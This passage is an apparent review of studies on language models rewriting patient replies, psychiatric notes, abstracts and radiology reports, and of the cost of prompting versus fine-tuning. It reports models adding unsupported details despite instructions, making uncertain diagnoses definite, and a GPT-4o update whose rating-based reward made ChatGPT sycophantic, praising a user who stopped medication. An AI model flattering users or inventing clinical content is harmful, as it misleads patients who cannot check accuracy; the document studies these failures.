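Luo and colleagues write that judges consistently found the more restricted, refined version less empathetic. This is true of the edits by Llama and Qwen3, but for those by Gemini and Mistral, the Qwen3 judge rated most pairs a tie and slightly preferred the refined version. Since Luo and colleagues consider Qwen3 the better judge, the refined prompt may not make Gemini's edits any less empathetic.

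The same claim does not hold for direct generation, the least restricted method. Both judges preferred Gemini's directly generated replies to its edits, but they preferred Qwen3 14B's edits to its directly generated replies. The judges disagreed about Mistral.

No patient compared the two kinds of edit. The only human check on the judges came from three patients, who compared physicians' replies with Gemini's. The group's earlier paper, *Assessing Empathy in Large Language Models with Real-World Physician-Patient Interactions*, gives reason for caution about so small a panel. In that study, three patients compared physicians' replies with those of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 on 70 questions, and their agreement was worse than chance (Fleiss' kappa of −0.15). By majority vote, they found GPT-4 more empathetic in 73% of cases, while most versions of the model judge chose it in about 92%.

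One disagreement in that study involved a patient with priapism, a prolonged erection that can need urgent treatment. The physician replied that trazodone, the patient's sleeping medicine, could be contributing and recommended stopping it. GPT-4 discussed the patient's sleep, suggested reviewing the medicines and added, "Don't worry, we'll work together", but didn't tell him to stop trazodone. The patients found the physician's reply more empathetic, but every version of the model judge chose GPT-4's. A developer who relied only on the model judge's assessment of empathy would pick the reply without the essential instruction. Editing the physician's reply makes this omission less likely, because the instruction is already in the text the model is given.

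### Editing and direct generation on 14 questions

Luo and colleagues conclude that editing physicians' replies is "fundamentally superior" to generating replies from scratch. They compared three methods, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 14 general medical questions. They had excluded questions that needed the patient's record, and direct generation could not have answered those properly.

| Method | Recall, all facts pooled | Precision, all facts pooled | F1, all facts pooled | Recall, averaged over replies |
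|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined editing | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Simple editing | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Direct generation | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

The difference between the two prompts, from 0.95 to 0.99, is only about three facts if these replies were of average length and so contained about 80 facts in total. The 14 questions also come from the set of 163 that the team used throughout, so the refined prompt may have been tested on replies that the team had used to refine it.

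Luo and colleagues edited all the replies with the refined prompt, using all four models, to compare their empathy. They could have tested the prompt's fidelity on all these edits, and it needed that larger test, but they report fidelity only for Gemini on these 14 questions. It is therefore unknown whether the prompt would reduce the much larger number of additions by Llama, Mistral and Qwen3, although a hospital using one of those models would gain the most from a reduction.

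The gap between editing and direct generation is far too large to be chance. But the generating model never saw the physician's reply, so its recall of 0.39 means that its replies differed from one physician's, not necessarily that they were wrong. A program that returned the physician's reply unchanged would score 1.00 on both measures.

Physicians also differ in what they include, so a second urologist's reply might have scored low as well. Luo and colleagues didn't test this. At Dartmouth, where clinicians' replies matched each other poorly, models with a plain prompt covered only 26% to 31% of what the clinicians had written. When Seegmiller and colleagues compared only the themes of drafts and replies, such as test results or plans for follow-up, the F1 score rose from 0.10–0.16 to 0.47–0.58. The drafts often covered the same topics as the replies but gave different details.

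### Asking clinicians about generated replies

A fairer test of direct generation would give the model the patient's record and ask clinicians whether the reply is right. Another Mayo Clinic team did this for radiation oncology in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), using 51 patient messages that needed clinical judgment. Gemini 2.5 Flash first retrieved the relevant parts of the record, and then GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a reply. Six clinicians with access to the same records rated these replies and the drafts from Epic's built-in tool, without knowing which system wrote each one.

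On a five-point scale for overall quality, GPT-4.1 averaged 4.27, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.39 and Epic's tool 2.95. The clinicians thought about 70% of the replies from GPT-4.1 and Gemini needed no editing, compared with 28% of Epic's. The systems differed most on completeness and empathy, and less on correctness.

These ratings are good evidence that a generated reply can be suitable even if it differs from what a physician would have written, but they don't establish that such replies are safe. Cao and colleagues left physicians' own replies out of the ratings and excluded messages that depended on earlier conversations or attached images. The clinicians agreed fairly well about empathy (a weighted kappa of 0.61) but poorly about correctness (0.25), which matters more for safety. They also judged how much editing a reply needed without having to send it to a patient.

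No study has yet had the same clinicians evaluate both generated and edited replies. Researchers would need to take one set of messages, generate replies with access to the record, edit physicians' replies with the refined prompt, and have clinicians check both for errors without knowing which method was used. For now, the advantage of editing is that a physician has already made the medical decisions and a good model mostly preserves them. However, the physician still has to write the reply first and check the edited version afterwards.

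The Mayo study also did not test a fine-tuned model. Luo and colleagues prefer editing by prompt partly because they consider fine-tuning expensive, and they cite the Oxford finding that warmth training makes models less reliable. But the Oxford models answered questions from their own knowledge. A fine-tuned editor would be given the physician's facts, and its training examples could include edits that add no information. Such training might reduce the information that small open models add, or it might cause the side effects seen in the Oxford study.

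## Rewriting other medical texts: what is kept, lost and added

The Mayo Clinic team edited short replies that physicians had written for patients. Psychiatric notes, research abstracts and radiology reports are harder to rewrite because their authors write them for other professionals, often in shorthand. When models make these texts kinder or simpler, they add unsupported details. In some tests, the models lost about half the facts or turned a possible diagnosis into a definite one.

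### Answers from scratch and rewritten answers

*Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (Barone, Di Serio and colleagues, April 2026) compared answers that models wrote from scratch with their rewrites of existing answers. The study used 50 questions from MedQuAD, whose answers come from US government health websites, and 50 from iCliniq, where doctors answer patients online. The models were Mixtral and Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2 (both 2023), and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (all 2025). Gemini often refused to answer without more clinical context, so the team tested it only on rewriting.

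The study is mainly a test of simplification, because its "empathy prompt" asked for simple words, short sentences and better readability scores, and didn't mention feelings. The plain prompt asked for a formal, scientific answer in the third person. The rewriting prompt supplied the existing answer and asked for a clearer version in a "professional, supportive tone", with the same meaning and no new information.

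Barone and colleagues measured reading level with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

GPT-5's answers to the MedQuAD questions fell from reading grade 16.9 with the plain prompt to 10.0 with the empathy prompt. Much of this drop is probably because the plain prompt asked for scientific prose. It is fairer to compare the original answers with their rewrites. The originals were at grade 11.5, and the rewrites by GPT-5, Med-PaLM 2 and Mixtral were between 10.3 and 11.2, a drop of about one grade at most.

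Rewriting changed the tone much more. An emotion classifier labeled "caring" as the main emotion in 8% of the original MedQuAD answers and 76.5% of the versions rewritten by Mixtral and Med-PaLM 2.

### Similarity to the original answer

Barone and colleagues checked whether the meaning was kept by using cosine similarity between embeddings, as Marquardt and Brule did. Rewritten answers scored 0.84 to 0.93 against the originals, and answers written from scratch mostly scored 0.78 to 0.85. The empathy prompt changed the scores of GPT-5, Med-PaLM 2 and Mixtral by at most 0.02.

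Like the Mayo team's fact scores, this measure is bound to favour rewriting, because the model starts from the text its answer is compared with. Barone and colleagues also acknowledge that the score doesn't capture wrong doses or missing clinical details. For example, a similarity score could easily miss the warning lost in one of their examples, about the side effects of ibuprofen. The physician warns of ulcers, especially with high doses or long use. GPT-5's answer from scratch lists mild stomach discomfort, nausea and dizziness, describes them as usually temporary, and never mentions ulcers.

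### What experts and patients preferred

Medical experts rated the answers for accuracy, style and precision, and patients rated them for trust, clarity and emotional tone, all out of five. One passage in the paper calls the expert assessment "simulated", but the results tables, appendix and discussion of limitations describe human experts, so the word is probably a mistake. The table shows the results for the iCliniq consultations.

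| Answer | Similarity | Accuracy (experts) | Trust (patients) | Emotional tone (patients) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | – | 5.00 | 4.60 | 4.65 |
| GPT-5, plain prompt | 0.85 | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.75 |
| GPT-5, empathy prompt | 0.83 | 3.50 | 4.85 | 4.88 |
| GPT-5, rewriting | 0.91 | 3.00 | 4.95 | 4.96 |
| Med-PaLM 2, plain prompt | 0.80 | 2.50 | 4.20 | 4.15 |
| Med-PaLM 2, empathy prompt | 0.80 | 1.50 | 4.55 | 4.50 |
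| Med-PaLM 2, rewriting | 0.93 | 3.00 | 4.88 | 4.90 |
| Mixtral, plain prompt | 0.78 | 3.00 | 4.30 | 4.25 |
| Mixtral, empathy prompt | 0.78 | 2.00 | 4.40 | 4.35 |
| Mixtral, rewriting | 0.89 | 3.00 | 4.75 | 4.80 |

Patients liked the rewritten answers best, while the experts rated them well below the physicians' own answers. For GPT-5, the experts' accuracy ratings fell at each step as the patients' ratings rose. Claude's accuracy rating dropped from 5.00 with the plain prompt to 1.50 with the empathy prompt, yet patients trusted the empathy-prompt version slightly more.

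The expert ratings are very weak evidence, though. Each rewritten answer has a mean accuracy of 3.00 with a standard deviation of 2.83. On a five-point scale, that is possible only with two scores, a 1 and a 5, so one expert evidently found the rewriting perfectly accurate and the other found it completely inaccurate. The form collected only numbers, so the second expert's objections are unknown. At least one other figure must be wrong, because a mean precision of 4.00 with the same standard deviation would require a score of 6.

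The physicians' answers also received a perfect 5.00 on every expert measure, so no rewritten version could have scored higher. The experts rated the rewritten answers more favorably on MedQuAD, scoring their accuracy between 4.00 and 5.00. Patients strongly preferred the rewritten MedQuAD answers, perhaps because the originals were reference articles rather than replies to a person. They rated the originals 2.30 for emotional tone, compared with 4.20 to 4.90 for the rewritten versions.

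Experts and patients sometimes agree about tone. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a meta-analysis, finds that AI replies are rated about one standard deviation more empathetic than clinicians' replies. The results are similar for patients, clinicians and other raters. However, in *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording*, 129 participants found clinicians' discharge texts from an emergency eye service more empathetic than GPT-5's.

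Patients can judge whether a reply comforts them but usually can't tell whether it is correct. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reports that replies with higher empathy ratings sometimes agreed less with the scientific consensus and had more potential for harm. Clinicians therefore still need to check replies that patients trust.

### Psychiatric notes in kinder language

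Many patients can now read their doctors' notes about them. Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026), in *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, had GPT-3.5 rewrite 63 notes by 19 psychiatrists from a German hospital's outpatient clinics, after translating them into English. The notes averaged 88 words.

The team refined the prompt on other notes for several months. They instructed the model to use empathetic, easy language and keep the original wording of assessments where possible, and specified that the note "must contain only patient information that is explicitly stated". The rewritten notes were still 39% longer on average.

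Three psychiatrists compared the versions and counted the errors in 20 of the pairs. They found 134, or 6.7 per note. The examples in the table come from the full set of 63.

| Kind of error | Errors in 20 notes | Notes affected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculation | 55 | 95% | The family doctor's holiday "may impact their ongoing care" |
| Added emotion | 13 | 35% | A patient who "apologizes" for a missed appointment now "expressed regret" |
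| Psychiatric term misread | 14 | 60% | "No suicidality" becomes no suicidal thoughts |
| Symptom misread | 15 | 45% | A patient who feels they sleep now feels they don't |
| Wrong person | 10 | 40% | The patient's difficulty in setting boundaries becomes the father's |
| Abbreviation or term misread | 12 | 50% | A package size becomes "three times a day" |
| Sentence structure | 15 | 55% | An end to self-harm with paracetamol reads like stopping a medicine |

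The package-size error is the most dangerous, since a patient could take three times the intended dose of an antidepressant. But "n3" is a German prescription code that was left untranslated, so a model working on the original German might have understood it. The change to "No suicidality" is subtler, because the psychiatrist had ruled out suicidal thoughts, intentions and behaviour, but the new wording covers only thoughts.

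Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues report no omissions, and suggest that the prompt's emphasis on preserving content prevented them. But the narrower statement about suicide, which they classed as a misinterpretation, also loses information. Agreement among the three psychiatrists was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.67. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but differences of opinion are unlikely to explain the finding of speculation in 19 of 20 notes.

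This model added information that wasn't stated in the notes, even though the prompt prohibited it. The ban may still have prevented some errors, because the team didn't test the same notes without it. They also didn't test the notes with a newer model.

An earlier study, *Generative artificial intelligence writing open notes* (Kharko, McMillan and colleagues, 2024), compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by having each rewrite three fictional notes by a British general practitioner (GP). The prompt was a single sentence asking for an understandable and empathetic version. None of the six GPs who reviewed the results would have used GPT-3.5's note on diabetes unchanged, but three would have used GPT-4's. All six accepted GPT-4's notes on depression and suspected bowel cancer.

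The GPs still noticed additions and omissions. One wrote that the letters "strongly recommend" weight loss, which the original had not even implied, and complained that a version had ignored the whole physical examination. The reading level also rose, from grades 4–7 to grades 8–11. The original notes scored as easy because the formula rates short words and short sentences as easy, even when the words are abbreviations that a patient can't understand.

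### Facts missing from simplified abstracts

In *Prevalent knowledge omissions*, Chen and Wang (2026) studied what happens when patients use a model to simplify medical research. They asked six models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1, to rewrite 100 abstracts about drugs, chemicals and diseases. The prompts set a middle-school or postgraduate reading level, and some also asked for text 75% longer or shorter. They used model versions available in spring 2025.

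GPT-4 then reduced each text to links between a disease and a related factor. For example, if an abstract links a disease to a drug and to smoking, and the rewritten version links it to smoking and stress, the model has kept one link (smoking), lost one (the drug) and added one (stress). Luo and colleagues' fact-recall and fact-precision use the same idea, but Chen and Wang count only links to diseases.

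Llama 3.1 8B did much worse than the other models, which kept about 42% of all the links found in either the original or the rewrite at the two reading levels. For these other models, about 47% of the links appeared only in the original, and most of the rest were additions. Middle-school versions lost 6 to 13 percentage points more than postgraduate ones. Even when the models had to lengthen a text, they lost at least 32% of the links, so lack of space doesn't fully explain the losses.

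Leaving out a detail can be reasonable, because a patient may not need the name of a gene or an enzyme. Causes and disease mechanisms made up at least 40% of the lost links. But about 24% concerned complications and risk factors and 18% concerned drugs, information that can affect a patient's decisions. Chen and Wang count every link equally, so their results don't measure how many important facts were missing. GPT-4 did the counting, but two researchers checked 30% of its output and found error rates below 10%.

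Chen and Wang then wrote corrective prompts that targeted the most common kinds of loss and addition, and told the models to follow the source. For most models, the shares of kept, lost and added links changed by less than 10 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B improved more, probably because it had lost so many links at first. Unlike the Mayo team's refined prompt, these prompts did not explicitly forbid new information. A stricter prompt might have reduced the additions, but not necessarily the omissions, which were far more common.

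### From "possible" to definite

A rewritten text can mention the right disease and still mislead the patient about how likely it is. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) collected 1,200 hospital documents containing phrases such as "possible pneumonia" and "no evidence of" a disease. They asked three models from 2025 to rewrite the documents in plain language for patients. A second, guarded prompt also told the models to add no diagnoses and to keep uncertain statements uncertain.

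The table shows the change from the plain prompt to the guarded one. The last two columns cover only the findings the model kept.

| Model | Findings kept | Same certainty | Made definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% → 37% | 34% → 43% | 45% → 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% → 48% | 39% → 46% | 43% → 37% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% → 51% | 38% → 48% | 43% → 34% |

BERTScore, another measure of similarity, stayed around 82% throughout and did not reveal the problem. The table may overstate the losses, because a program looked for each finding by its medical name or a listed synonym and could have missed a good everyday description.

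*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a model judge instead and found less distortion. When five models simplified single sentences from radiology reports for patients, certainty changed in 12.5% to 26.8% of cases. When they simplified whole reports, it changed in only 2% to 5% of the sentences that the judge could match, though the researchers had not validated this version of the test with human raters. Most models increased certainty more often than they reduced it, but Llama 3.3 70B was the exception on medical sentences.

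Newer and larger models still changed the certainty of radiology sentences when paraphrasing them, GPT-5.4 in 19.0% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 27.4%. The share of sentences that Claude Haiku 4.5 had made more certain rose from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five. A clinic that has one model simplify a report and another make it kinder should therefore compare the final version with the original report, not with the previous draft.

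### Which errors depend on the model or the prompt

Added information is the most persistent error. It appeared in rewrites of physicians' replies, psychiatric and GP notes, and research abstracts, but its frequency varies greatly between models. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports the same error in the opposite task, turning patients' own accounts into clinical language. The share of rewrites with invented details ranged from 5% for Gemma 3 12B to 39% for Ministral 8B.

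People also add information when they simplify. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* reports that content unsupported by the source appeared at a rate of 40.6% in plain-language summaries by human experts and 9.6% in scientific summaries by language models. The two groups wrote for different readers, so this doesn't show that models are more faithful. Some of the human additions were probably explanations that helped the reader. A clinician checking a rewritten text has to distinguish such explanations from invented facts.

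How much a model omits depends on the text and the instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 92% of the facts when the Mayo team asked it to make short replies more empathetic, but only 47% of the findings when Du and colleagues asked it to put long hospital documents into plain language. Different scoring explains some of this gap, but a request to simplify also encourages omissions. A request for more empathy more often leads the model to add reassurance, advice or guesses. When a prompt asks for both, the output needs checking for both omissions and additions.

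Different models also exaggerate certainty, and instructing them not to has only a limited effect. Belem and colleagues tested such instructions only on scientific text, where the share of paraphrases that changed the certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. Checking each "possible" or "likely" in the original against the new version, as with each dose, might be more reliable.

Perhaps few of these errors are serious. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, a meta-analysis of 38 studies, found clinically significant errors in about 1% of rewritten reports. At that rate, a hospital that sent out 10,000 simplified reports unchecked would give about 100 patients a version that could misstate their diagnosis or its severity. Clinicians generally rated the reports as accurate, but were less confident about releasing them to patients without supervision.

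## What each approach costs in computing, data and expert time

A model can't safely reword medical advice without a clinician checking the result, and the clinician's time costs far more than the computing. A training run the size of the Oxford one costs only a few dollars in chip time. Prompting a current model costs a clinic between about ten dollars and a few thousand dollars a year. Training is therefore cheap, and the common claim that fine-tuning for empathy is too expensive has more basis when applied to hosting and expert labour.

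### Where the claim comes from

Luo and colleagues write that fine-tuning for empathy takes substantial computing and domain expertise, "making it costly and time-intensive". They cite *The shaky foundations of large language models and foundation models* (Wornow, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a review of 84 models trained on patients' records. The review does not measure the cost of fine-tuning any of them. The high up-front costs it mentions are for creating a large model from scratch, which can occupy hundreds of chips for months. Wornow and colleagues expect that adapting an existing model is one way hospitals will save money.

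Wornow and colleagues ask other researchers to measure hardware costs and to compare fine-tuning with prompting. They describe fine-tuning as more accurate and prompting as simpler and more flexible to deploy.

Luo and colleagues' other source, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models for Natural Language Processing* (Wiggins and Tejani, 2022), is an article about radiology published before ChatGPT came out. Kogan, Nguyen and colleagues at Google (2026) repeat in *Retcon* that fine-tuning is "much more expensive than prompting". They rely on papers from 2023 and 2024, one of them about detecting phishing, and did not test fine-tuning themselves.

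### The computing cost of a training run

A standard rule estimates the work of training a model:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. LoRA needs somewhat fewer because it doesn't adjust the original weights.

Ibrahim and colleagues trained on 3,667 replies for two epochs. At 1,024 tokens per reply, a generous allowance, the model would process 7.5 million tokens. An H100, a common data-centre chip, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its theoretical maximum. The costs below assume each chip rents for $4 an hour.

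| Model size | Operations | Time on one chip | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ | 15 minutes | $1 |
| 70 billion parameters | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2.2 hours | $9 |

The larger model doesn't fit on one H100, so a developer would split the 2.2 hours of computing among several chips. A small run may also use the chips less efficiently than assumed here. Even with four times the hours at twice the hourly rent, training the larger model would cost only about $70.

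On the same assumptions, training all four open Oxford models would cost about $17 for two epochs and about $83 for the full ten. The largest fine-tuning project described earlier, Vanderbilt's model trained on half a million replies, used four older chips for five days, or 480 chip-hours. That would cost $1,920 even at the H100 rental rate.

Rewriting the replies and grading the test results can easily cost more than the training itself. Having a model rewrite the 3,667 replies would cost up to about $48 with GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of OpenAI's two newest models. Grading the study's almost 440,000 test replies with the same model would cost about $400, assuming 400 tokens for each reply and its reference answers and ten for each verdict. A developer testing a single model would need far fewer replies, but testing would probably still cost more than training.

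### A year of replies to patients

Suppose a clinic sends 100,000 replies a year. Its prompt contains 2,000 tokens of instructions and sample replies. Each patient's message adds 110 tokens, about the average in the Mayo Clinic study, and each reply the model writes is 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

The clinic pays full price for the instructions every time it sends them, unless the provider caches them. A provider that caches the instructions stores them in processed form and charges much less to reuse them. The table uses November 2026 prices from OpenAI's *Flagship models* for the two GPT-6.2 models, a September price from OpenAI for GPT-6 Luna and a June price from Anthropic for Claude Haiku 4.5.

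| Model | Input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output | Year without caching | Year with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | $2,488 | $968 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $622 | $242 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $0.10 | $5.00 | $311 | $131 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $31 | $13 |

The provider also charges for storing the instructions. With OpenAI's 12-hour option, storing them twice a day adds $7 a year for Sol and $29 for Astra. According to Anthropic, its five-minute cache pays for itself after one reuse and its one-hour cache after two.

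Marquardt and Brule argue that long prompts cost more to run, and Kogan and colleagues make the same point about prompts with many examples. Caching removes most of this cost. With Sol, the clinic's 2,000 tokens of instructions cost $400 a year at full price and $20 with caching.

Patient records and the model's reasoning can cost more than the instructions. Most patients' questions need information from their records, which the clinic can't reuse for the next patient. Adding 10,000 tokens of records to every message would cost $2,000 a year with Sol. Many current models also reason before they answer, and providers charge for this hidden reasoning as output. A thousand tokens of it per reply would add another $1,000 a year. A fine-tuned model would also need the records, and might need the reasoning.

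Editing uses less text. The Mayo team's refined prompt, the patient's question and the physician's reply total about 450 tokens, and the edited reply is about 100 tokens. A year of edits with Sol would cost $190 without caching.

### The physician's time

Editing also requires a physician to compare each result with the original. If each comparison takes 30 seconds, checking 100,000 edits takes about 833 hours and costs $125,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. That is more than 600 times the cost of the computing. The physician also has to write the original reply, but would have done so without the model.

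The model's drafts could save that writing time if physicians use them. Reading a 150-word draft takes about 38 seconds at an ordinary reading speed. If writing a reply takes two minutes and used drafts need no changes, physicians must use about 31% of drafts to recover the time they spend reading them. Staff in the New York study used 19.4%. At that rate, the clinic would lose about 395 hours a year, worth $59,000. This estimate is rough because physicians may skip some drafts and correct others.

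One second of a physician's time on every message costs $4,167 a year, more than any model in the table. The cheapest model could therefore cost a clinic more overall if its replies take even slightly longer to check.

### Hosting a fine-tuned model

A clinic that prompts a commercial model pays nothing while the model is idle. A clinic that fine-tunes an open model usually has to rent or buy a chip to run it. Renting one H100 around the clock at $4 an hour costs $35,040 a year. A 70-billion-parameter model at normal precision needs at least two H100s, which cost $70,080 a year.

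The chip would be idle for most of the year. An 8-billion-parameter model that writes 100 tokens a second, one reply at a time, would finish the year's 20 million tokens in 56 hours, which would cost $222. The clinic could save most of the rent by using a cheaper chip, processing messages in batches, or paying a hosting company per use. Several departments could also share one model, with a different LoRA correction for each.

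Hosting is a cost of running any model locally, so the clinic would pay the same for the original Llama with an empathetic prompt.

### Models that customers can still fine-tune

Some companies fine-tune and host a model for the customer, who then pays by the token. OpenAI was the best-known provider, but it is closing the service. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026, and in July it excluded existing customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027.

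OpenAI's November price list includes fine-tuning only for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, both from 2025, and not for any GPT-6 model. Training costs $25 for GPT-4.1 and $5 for the mini version, presumably per million tokens. At those rates, a run the size of the Oxford one would cost about $188 with GPT-4.1 or $38 with the mini version.

OpenAI will shut down both models, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, on 14 January 2027, and customers' fine-tuned versions will stop working at the same time. A clinic that trained one at the start of December 2026 could use it for about six weeks, enough time for some 12,000 replies.

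Other services still offer fine-tuning. In the Microsoft blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila (2026) said that current customers of Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for AI models, could continue to fine-tune those two models. Tessl, a software company, reports that Google still offers fine-tuning of Gemini through Vertex AI and that Amazon offers it for Claude through Bedrock. Both are for business customers. A developer should check which models can be fine-tuned before collecting examples, because a provider may not offer fine-tuning for its newest ones.

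Anyone with the weights of an open model such as Llama or Qwen can train it with LoRA and keep using the result for as long as they like.

### Preparing and checking the examples

Labor makes up most of the cost of fine-tuning. At the Mayo Clinic, two medical students and a urology resident manually removed names, dates, addresses and other identifying details from 163 pairs of messages that were used only for testing. Fine-tuning needs many more messages, and removing these details matters more because a model can reveal private information from its training data. Wornow and colleagues list this among the risks of medical models.

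The table estimates the work for a modest project. The times are assumptions, and the hourly rates are $150 for clinicians and $40 for the people who remove identifying details.

| Task | Quantity | Time for each | Total hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing identifying details | 1,000 pairs of messages | 5 minutes | 83 | $3,300 |
| Checking replies that a model has rewritten | 1,000 replies | 2 minutes | 33 | $5,000 |
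| Writing kind replies from scratch | 1,000 replies | 10 minutes | 167 | $25,000 |
| Two physicians reviewing test replies | 163 replies | 2 minutes per physician | 11 | $1,600 |

A project needs a clinician either to write the examples or to check examples that a model has rewritten. The second option costs a fifth as much, which helps explain why most researchers used rewrites. Many also skipped most of the checking. Ibrahim and colleagues compared only 50 of their 3,667 rewrites with the originals. At two minutes each, checking all of them would have taken 122 hours and cost about $18,000, roughly a thousand times as much as training the four open models.

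A developer could save the first $3,300 by using public or invented conversations. These are less like the clinic's own messages, though, and the INSAIT study suggests that such a mismatch can reduce accuracy.

Prompting also takes labour. To make a model reply to English learners at a chosen level of difficulty, Kogan and colleagues wrote 20 conversations of 20 turns each, half as sample material for prompts and half for testing. They also needed a separate model to rate the difficulty of each turn, which a language expert had to validate. The method reduced the mean squared error against the requested level from 1.62 with instructions alone to 0.54. A clinic that wanted similar control over empathy would need a reliable automatic measure of it, and no good one exists.

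Software can write some of the prompt. Dingler had a program improve an instruction for sorting support tickets by urgency, and the number of tickets sorted correctly rose from six to seven out of eight. But people had to supply the tickets and the correct answers. The winning prompt also included some of the program's reasoning and a guideline that broke off halfway, and the process caught neither fault.

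Every approach requires the final task in the table, reviewing test replies, because a prompted model can add false reassurance or unwanted advice as easily as a fine-tuned one.

### The break-even point

Fine-tuning can save money on each message, because the model no longer needs long instructions and a smaller model may do the job. Suppose that fine-tuning costs F more to set up than prompting, each prompted reply costs p, and each reply from the fine-tuned model costs f. After n messages, the two approaches cost the same when

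pn = F + fn, so n = F / (p − f)

If f is equal to p or higher, fine-tuning never pays for itself.

The fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 mini costs $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens. If the prompt contained no instructions, the clinic would pay 0.07 cents a reply. The table compares this with the cost of the prompted models, first counting only the $38 for training and then adding the cost of having people prepare 1,000 rewritten examples, which brings the total to about $8,400.

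| Prompted model | Cost per reply (p) | Break-even, training only | Break-even, training and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, no caching | 2.49 cents | 1,600 messages | 350,000 messages |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, caching | 0.97 cents | 4,200 messages | 940,000 messages |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, no caching | 0.62 cents | 6,900 messages | 1.5 million messages |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, caching | 0.24 cents | 22,000 messages | 5 million messages |
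| GPT-6 Luna, no caching | 0.03 cents | Never | Never |

At 100,000 messages a year, the clinic would take three and a half years to recover the full cost compared with Astra without caching, and 50 years compared with Sol with caching. OpenAI will have shut down GPT-4.1 mini long before either date. The example is still useful because another company might charge similar prices for a small fine-tuned model.

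Renting its own H100 would add $35,040 a year to F. The clinic would have to send about 1.4 million messages a year before prompting Astra without caching cost as much as the rent alone, or 14.5 million before prompting Sol with caching did. A large hospital group might send 1.4 million messages a year, but one clinic would not.

These calculations assume that the replies are equally good and take the same time to check. A second of a physician's time costs 4.2 cents, which is more than the difference in computing cost in any row of the table. If replies from the fine-tuned model took five seconds less to check than Sol's, the clinic would recover the $8,400 after about 40,000 messages, or less than five months. If they took one second longer, it would never recover the money. A developer should therefore measure how long physicians take to check each model's replies before comparing token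 prices.

### Repeating the tests when the model changes

A tested prompt or fine-tuned model stays reliable only while the underlying model stays the same. OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 21 months after its release, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, after 16 months. The company promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or legal reasons require a faster change. But it announced the shutdown of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 October 2026, only three months ahead.

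The 2024 version of GPT-4o that the Oxford team trained will be unavailable through OpenAI's standard service after January, so other researchers won't be able to repeat that part of the study there.

OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests through the old and new models and compare the results before switching. In Dingler's example, again a system that ranks support tickets by urgency, changing the base model while keeping the same prompt lowers agreement with the correct rankings from 97.4% to 91.2%. The new model also gives nine of the most urgent tickets a lower priority. In a clinic, a similar fault might make a warning sound less urgent.

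A prompt usually works in some form on the new model, so the clinic mainly has to pay for testing, which costs about $1,600 each time if two physicians review 163 replies. The clinic has to repeat fine-tuning on the new model, but it can reuse the examples, so the extra cost is again small if the provider offers fine-tuning for that model. If it doesn't, the clinic has to move to another provider or go back to a prompt.

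The clinic can avoid forced changes by running an open model itself, whether prompted or fine-tuned. But the model then won't improve, and its medical knowledge will become outdated.

Even prompting can depend on a provider's other products. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its service for storing reusable prompts and its tool for testing models, and advised customers to move the prompts into their own software. A clinic that kept its prompts and test questions in its own files would not lose them in the shutdown.

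Dingler points out that ordinary software tests cost almost nothing to repeat, whereas every test of a prompt costs money. The number of model calls equals the number of test questions times the replies per question times the steps per reply. This expense may lead developers to test too little. The computing is still cheap compared with the physicians' review, and skipping tests can be expensive. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to a refund policy that its chatbot had invented.

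### How quickly a fault can be fixed

A clinic also needs to know how long a faulty model will keep writing to patients. OpenAI faced this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users. In one widely shared conversation, it praised a user who said they had stopped taking their medication.

According to OpenAI, the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Automatic tests and a trial with a small group of users gave good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

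OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

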